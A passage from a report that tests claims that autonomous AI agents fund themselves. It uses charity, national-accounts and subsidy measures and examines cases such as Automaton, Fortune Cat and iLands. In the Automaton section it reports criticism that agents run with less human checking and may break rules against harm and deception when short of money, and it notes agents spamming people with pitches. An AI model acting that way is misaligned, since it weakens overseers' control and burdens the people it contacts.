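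The test still cuts the number of agents to audit from 1,000 to 58. A second test with the same error rates would keep 6 of the 8 true cases and only 2 or 3 of the false ones, if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Running the three-month ratio and then the alarm on the same ledger wouldn't meet that condition, because a missing model bill would distort both. Asking the model provider who pays the agent's account would be a much better second test.

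Investigators can also correct the overall count without finding out which passes are false. The formula subtracts the false-pass rate from the share that passed, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-pass rate. Here 5.75% passed, so the estimate is 0.75% ÷ 75%, or 1% of the group, which is correct. If the investigator believed the false-pass rate was 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise to 2.3%. When true cases are this rare, a small mistake about the false-pass rate can throw the estimate off by more than the true share itself. To measure that rate, investigators would need a set of agents whose full accounts somebody had already audited.

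### How other fields measure dependence

American tax officials already judge whether charities depend on a sponsor, European statisticians do the same for state-owned companies, and economists do so for subsidised lenders.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a US organisation can qualify as a public charity if at least one-third of its total support comes from the public or the government. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10% if it keeps trying to attract new public support and other facts, such as who governs it, also suggest that it is publicly supported. Both tests use total support over five years. A charity that passes either test qualifies for the current year and the next, and an established charity loses its status after failing both tests for two consecutive years.

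A charity trying to pass the public support test can count each donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of its total support, though the full amount counts in the total. Donors with certain ties, such as relatives, count as one donor. In 1966, when such a cap was 1%, the IRS explained that it exists because the money has to come from a wide segment of the public, not just a few individuals or families.

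This test would be too easy for the invented agent to pass, because it measures how broad support is rather than whether it is enough. From month 9 to month 12, customers paid the agent $450 and its creator paid $160 by card, for a total of $610. The large client's $240 and the creator's $160 would each count only up to $12.20. If the other customers were all small, public support would come to about $234, or 38% of the total. The agent would pass the one-third test even though it covers barely half its costs without the large client.

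A second charity test fits an agent with customers better. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, it counts receipts from a charity's related activities as well as gifts, and caps the combined share of support from investment income and unrelated business at one-third. Both tests still appear in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025).

Charities can leave unusually large, unexpected gifts from disinterested donors out of the calculation. This exception is meant to protect them, since one huge gift could push the public's share below a third. Leaving out a similar payment to an agent would make it harder for the agent to pass. I think that is a good reason to leave it out, or at least to show the result both ways.

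In European national accounts, a government-controlled company generally counts as a market producer, outside the government sector, if its sales cover more than 50% of its production costs over at least three years. Gains from rising asset prices and lump sums that the government pays to cover a loss don't count as sales. This is much like leaving an agent's trading gains and top-ups out of its earned coverage. Production costs include wear on equipment and net interest, so a similar test for agents would count the use of a creator's old computer as a cost.

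Besides the 50% figure, statisticians check whether a state-owned company that sells only to the government won the work in open competition. The same check would be useful when an agent's largest client has some connection to its creator. Payment from a client that compared several sellers and chose the agent at the market price is stronger evidence of earned income than payment from one that never looked at an alternative.

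The European threshold is also too low for an agent. The invented agent's three-month coverage passes 50% in month 8, when it would have failed the no-support test. A state-owned company can survive at 51% because the government pays the rest, but an agent at 51% can't pay all its costs once its savings run out.

The third precedent doesn't use a share of income or costs. *Assessing Development Finance Institutions* (1992) proposed the Subsidy Dependence Index for lenders that receive public support, because ordinary measures of profit gave governments and donors a poor picture of what those lenders really cost. Schreiner and Yaron (1999), in *The Subsidy Dependence Index and Recent Attempts to Adjust It*, give the formula as:

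> index = (m × E + A × (m − c) + K − P) ÷ revenue from lending

Here, m is what the public money could have earned elsewhere, E is the lender's average equity, A is its average public debt, and c is the interest rate it pays on that debt. K is the total of expenses that somebody else paid and cash grants recorded as revenue. P is the reported profit.

Their example is a lender that reported a profit of 200. It had 1,100 of equity and 200 of public debt, on which it paid 5% when the money could have earned 10%. It also received a grant of 400, and somebody else paid 100 of its expenses. The subsidy was 110 for the equity, 10 for the debt and 500 for the grant and expenses, minus the profit of 200, or 420 in total. Its revenue from lending was also 420, so the index was 1.00. Despite its reported profit, the lender would have had to double what it earned on its loans to do without the subsidy.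 A negative index would mean that it could have paid for the public money it used and still broken even.

A simpler version for agents would divide the shortfall by outside income. Over the whole year, the invented agent fell $460 short on income of $740, a ratio of 0.62, so its customers would have had to pay 62% more for it to break even. For months 9 to 12 the ratio is −0.11, so it could have lost 11% of its income and still covered its costs. Without the large client it is 0.90. The ratio contains the same information as coverage, but "customers would have to pay 90% more" may be easier to understand than "coverage was 53%".

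Schreiner and Yaron warn that the index measures whether a lender could do without subsidy over a short period such as a year, not whether it would be profitable as a private business. Schreiner argues in *How To Measure The Subsidy Received By A Development Finance Institution* that the index understates subsidy because it doesn't treat every subsidy as equity, which has a cost for as long as the lender uses it. An agent can likewise keep benefiting from an old gift, for instance by trading with money its creator deposited at launch.

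| Precedent | Threshold | Period | Large single payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public support test | One-third of support, or 10% with other evidence | Five years together | Each donor's gifts count up to 2% of total support |
| European 50% rule | Sales above half of production costs | At least three years | Sales to the government need extra checks |
| Subsidy Dependence Index | Zero or below means no subsidy needed | Usually a year | No separate limit |

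Only the index's threshold corresponds to breaking even. The other two have lower thresholds because they sort organisations into categories, which doesn't require knowing whether an organisation would survive alone. For an agent, 1 is the natural threshold for self-funding, since anything less means that money from somebody else or from a reserve is covering the difference.

The precedents are more useful on the other two questions. Both tests with a fixed threshold use periods of several years, so that one unusual year can't change an organisation's status. Few agents have existed for three years, and the prices they pay for models can change within months, so a shorter period makes sense for them, as long as it includes several rounds of customer payments. The charity rules also let an organisation fail the test for a year before it loses its status. A similar grace period would be a sensible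 way to avoid switching an agent's label between self-funding and dependent from month to month.

A 2% cap on each payer would be too strict for most agents, because an agent with ten equal customers would lose four-fifths of its countable income. Reporting a second coverage figure that excludes the largest payer also shows how much the agent depends on that payer, while the main figure still counts all the income.

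Literature searches found no accepted threshold for calling an agent self-funding. Qu and colleagues set the threshold at break-even but don't specify the period to measure or how many customers the revenue must come from. Without an agreed standard, two investigators could examine the invented agent's accounts at the end of its first year and disagree about whether it was self-funding because one used three months and the other used six.

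## What the records of agents said to support themselves show

The choice between a three-month and a six-month period matters only when someone has an agent's full accounts. Most claims of self-support are based on a posted balance, a few sales or the word of whoever launched the agent. To compare these claims, an investigator can ask who supplied the starting money, who pays the running costs, who the customers are, how long a period the records cover, and whether an outsider can check them.

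### Automaton

The most prominent claim concerns Automaton, an open-source program from Conway Research. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, its founder, Sigil Wen, announced that he had built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The project's website also described the first automaton as already running and earning, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter.

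Each agent has its own wallet, can fund copies of itself, and can use stablecoins to buy servers and model calls from the project's hosting service, Conway Cloud. Before each action, the program gives the model its current credit balance. The agent spends less as that balance falls:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a top model and checks its scheduled tasks often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
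| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any revenue |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Because the agent cuts its spending, a long life is weak evidence that it has customers. Suppose an agent starts with $20 and spends $2 a day for eight days, 50 cents a day for six days and 10 cents a day for ten days. It lasts 24 days without earning anything, but would have lasted only ten at its original rate. If a reader tips it $3 on the last day, its earned coverage is 3.0 for the final ten days and 0.15 over its whole life.

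According to the project's documentation, an agent can survive only by doing honest work that others pay for. In practice, agents have at least two other ways to survive, top-ups from the creator and trading. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, mentions agents on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

Wen was paying for some of the infrastructure. In the interview, he said he loaded $1,000 of server credits at a time, agents used them up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. His cards were therefore behind the servers, although Pplware's article says an automaton has no credit card behind it, which may be true of its wallet. If the agents paid him full price for what they used, he was only financing the business, as any hosting company does when it buys hardware. If he gave the credits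 away, the agents' real costs were higher than their wallets showed. The summary doesn't make clear which he did.

We can learn little about any one agent from how quickly the credits ran out. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reports that Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents within days, so $1,000 split evenly among them would be less than six cents each.

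Some of the money may also have come from investors. People other than Wen launched a token called CONWAY, whose total quoted value briefly passed $11 million, and claimed that part of its trading fees would go to him. If he accepted those fees and spent them on servers, token traders were paying for some of the agents' computing.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many automatons earned more than they cost. Wen was vague about which strategies worked, and TBPN Digest explains that agents with a profitable method have no reason to advertise it. Human traders also keep such methods quiet, but Wen could have published the agents' total income and total cost without revealing how any of them made money. Pplware's article, published in August, six months after the launch, still describes only the design.

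According to the documentation, each automaton registers on Base through ERC-8004, so an outsider could collect the registered wallets and sort their inflows. The wallets don't show how many credits an agent received for free, so finding that out would need Conway's cooperation. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes the project as an open-source body with a closed-source "vital system".

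Any such study would have to include the agents that died. If 18,000 agents each started with $10 and staked everything they had on five even bets in a row, about 560 would end up with $320 and the rest with nothing. Before fees, the group as a whole would have gained nothing. A study of only the survivors would find hundreds of agents that appeared to have learned to support themselves.

### The objections to Automaton

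Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen on 19 February. He objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", meaning letting AI systems run for longer without people checking and correcting their results. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he thought this for now produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that with more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that he also disputed the word "sovereign", since the agents run on models from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

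Wen could answer that customers provide the feedback, because an agent that makes nothing useful will run out of money. This is true only if the agent depends on customers for its money. A sponsor can pay for slop indefinitely, and a trading agent doesn't have to make anything for anyone. Checking whether customers fund an agent would require the same accounts that are missing for the original claim. Even if they do, the answer wouldn't address Buterin's second worry, since people can pay for things that harm others.

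COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* makes a related criticism of the tiers. Automaton's built-in rules forbid harm and deception, but an agent in the critical tier seeks any revenue it can find, so it is then under the most pressure to break those rules. COAI Research also points out that the project has no external evaluation and gives full audit rights only to the agent's creator. It considers current versions probably incapable of serious harm.

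Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in the open, where people can watch how they develop. I find this hard to fully accept while the finances stay private, because whether the agents need people's money is one of the main things to watch.

### Fortune Cat and its 371 children

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article about its finances, Tiphis presents itself as an agent named Fortune Cat that runs on Conway Cloud. It reports that it had been running for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days, and had about $7.61 in credits left. Everything in the article is self-reported, including the claim that the agent wrote it.

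A section on revenue models that "actually work" lists technical articles, for which readers pay tips, as the main one. It doesn't give the amount of any tip or how much money Fortune Cat started with. If the agent started with $20 and earned nothing, it had spent about five cents an hour, and its remaining money would last about six more days. If it started with $5, it must have received at least $2.61 more than it had spent.

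The agent had also started 371 child agents, about one every 37 minutes, and all of them were dead. The article calls them short-lived workers, so they were probably closer to temporary helpers than to copies meant to earn their own income. They still cost money, and at five cents each the total would have been $18.55, more than twice the remaining balance.

The article ends with an address for tips. Anyone can look up the payments to that address, but not whether they were tips. The $7.61 is harder to check because it is a balance of Conway credits, which presumably only Conway and the account holder can see.

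### A wallet that nearly emptied while the agents kept running

A better-documented case comes from a small group of coding agents with one human operator, Leon. dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) gives the address of their shared wallet on Base, so readers can check the balance. The agents offered code reviews for 25 USDC and bug fixes for 60 USDC. By their own account they had earned nothing and spent 1 USDC, and on 2 May the wallet held 113.89 USDC. Their admission of zero income is fairly believable because it appears in what is partly an advertisement.

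The agents ran on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Grok, at least at first, and a program woke them every 30 minutes. The 1 USDC they spent wouldn't pay for much of that, so somebody else was almost certainly paying for the models, perhaps through flat-rate subscriptions. The post mentions a budget of €1.50 a day, later about €1, but if the wallet had paid those amounts, it would have spent 1 USDC within about a day.

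The starting sum is also unclear, since it is $100 in the headline and €100 in the text. If the headline is right, the wallet had gained nearly 15 USDC from somewhere, despite having no income.

Under the group's rules, the agents stop when the balance reaches zero. On 4 May somebody moved 113.89 USDC to another address, leaving less than a tenth of a cent, but according to an update to the post, the experiment would continue. The private key was on a single laptop. If the second address belongs to the agents, they still have their money. If it belongs to Leon, he took back nearly everything he had put in. Either way, the agents evidently didn't need a balance in the published wallet to keep running.

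Two trading agents have even thinner records. QuickNode's *Kenzonium smart wallet* (2026), a page showing an ERC-8004 registry entry on Base, describes its agent as "autonomous, profitable". The entry has two reviews, both from the same client. QuickNode also shows a second entry for the same wallet, registered less than 23 hours later, with no reviews. Neither entry includes financial accounts. Since the wallet is public, an investigator could work out its trading gain, but would still need to know who deposited the capital and who pays for the model.

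The other trading agent runs on a deposit and stops running when the deposit is gone. Its profile, *base executor*, lists eight completed work cycles and a survival state of "stable", which means the agent has enough money for at least three more days at its current rate of spending. So a creator could make almost any agent stable by adding to its deposit.

### Agents looking for work on iLands

The largest group of job-seeking agents belongs to iLands, a network where users create agents that can sell work to people and to one another. The company PawLogic launched it in July 2026. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that agents spend tokens to think and use tools, and that an agent with no tokens goes dormant but keeps its memory. These tokens are credits in the company's system, not coins on a blockchain.

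The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave these figures in a statement that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared in September. About 1,000 tokens buy a dollar's worth of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, or $3 to $10, and the average agent spends about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. Tang said the company was "covering a lot of that cost". Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 were dormant.

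Only 173 of 27,000 agents were dormant, but one would expect a number that low even if hardly any agents had found a customer. The starting grant alone lasts 13 to 43 days at the average rate. The network had been open for only about six weeks when Smith posted, and many agents were younger than that. People can also refill an agent's tokens, according to smartmania.cz's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*.

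Some did find customers. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, the company's home page, features several agents with outside sales:

| Agent | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | $105 | A contract to make a client easier to find in local searches |
| Miya | $100 | Rights to a two-song series |
| Arden | $25 | A history of a railway tunnel |
| Colin Grigson | $25 | A bassline for someone else's song |
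| Aria Darklight | $20 | A fantasy game adventure |

All of these are the company's own claims. It calls Arden's job the first "fully completed" case in its program for outside income, so the two larger deals may not have been fully paid at the time.

At 23 cents a day, Arden's $25 would cover 109 days, so an agent that sold one such report every three months would have earned coverage above 1. That depends on the company's price for tokens. If the true cost were twice as high, $25 would last 54 days. In late October iLands counted 77,508 active agents, which would cost nearly $18,000 a day at the same average rate. The five payments total $275, enough to run them all for about 22 minutes. The home page shows selected successes, so total outside income is probably higher, but iLands doesn't publish it.

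Much of what an agent earns inside iLands may be grant money passed between agents. Agents hire one another and pool their funds, and if a buyer is spending its starting tokens, the seller's income originally came from PawLogic. An agent named Sarah Kelly said its income came first from gifts, then from work on the platform, and then from an outside payment. That payment came from a podcast host. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes paying $5 by card for an article and another $3 for a longer version. The agent estimated its costs at a few hundred to a few thousand tokens a day, so $8 might last anywhere from less than three days to almost a month.

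The $8 Bronsdon paid is outside income, and he can confirm the order and show the work. He was also curious about the agents and got a newsletter article out of the purchase. The same goes for the income of Pip, the best-known iLands agent. Pip emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin in September to ask for small paid jobs, and Shevlin's post about the email got more than a million views. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, which cites iLands, one reader then gave Pip a $20 job and another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. Smartmania.cz reports that Shevlin bought the $50 piece. Only the payment record would settle who paid, but in neither account did the money come from Pip's creator.

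It is unclear how many people will pay for an agent's reflections once the novelty wears off. Pip told Shevlin that it had enough money to run for about two and a half months. At the average rate, that would take about 17,000 tokens, well above the largest starting grant, so either Pip was unusually cheap to run or somebody had already added money.

Most of the agents' offers seem to fail. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen pitches in three days, typically for research at around $25. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists others, including a $20 fact check and an offer to describe surveillance footage. One agent pitched Koebler a story about how agents are selling and "almost nobody's buying". An agent trying to interest a journalist isn't a reliable source, but it had little reason to make its own prospects look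 bad. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who studies AI welfare, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for donations or paid work. Buterin's remark about slop seems to fit many of these emails, and no agent's accounts include the time they waste.

The quality of agents' work may be part of the problem. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In 2025, even leading agents completed about 2.5% of the projects from start to finish, though newer models probably do better.

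### Experiments where the operator has the books

Some experiments avoid missing records because one organisation runs everything. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The first run lost money, but Anthropic reported better results from a second phase later that year. The customers, mostly Anthropic staff, chose what to buy, but many were also testing Claude, so their purchases are poor evidence of what strangers would pay.

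The published results described the shop's trading. An agent could make a profit on snacks and still earn far less than its model bill, which for Anthropic is an internal cost. Anthropic could calculate earned coverage exactly by adding the price of Claude's calls to the shop's other expenses.

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives several AI models their own computers and a shared chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. Sage pays for the models, and the donations go to the charity. Merchandise sales could count as outside income if the buyers were strangers, but the most likely customers are viewers who follow the project. The sponsor's role is at least public in both experiments, so they are easier to classify than agents that claim to have no sponsor.

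### Where each case stands

None of these cases has a complete, independently checked record, and none has enough evidence to count as self-funding. Truth Terminal, which became rich on paper from other people's tokens, is the only one where investor money clearly dominates.

| Case | What an outsider can check | Provisional status | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton agents | Registered wallets | Unresolved | Conway's list of credits sold, given away and used, including by agents that died |
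| Fortune Cat | Payments to its tip address | Unresolved | The starting sum and every later purchase of credits |
| dutchaiagency's agents | The shared wallet | Creator-supported | Model bills, and the owner of the address that received the 113.89 USDC |
| Kenzonium | Trades from its wallet | Unresolved | The source of its capital, and its model bill |
| base executor | Its wallet | Probably creator-supported | The depositor's identity, and any sales |
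| iLands agents as a group | A few customers' accounts | Creator-supported, largely through PawLogic's grants | Each agent's grants, refills and outside payments, with the full cost of its computing |
| Truth Terminal | Token holdings and sales | Investor-funded | Bills for its model and servers, and who pays them |
| Project Vend | Anthropic's published results | Creator-supported | The shop's accounts with Claude's calls at full price |
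| AI Village | The agents' public activity | Creator-supported | Sales to strangers, set against Sage's model bills |
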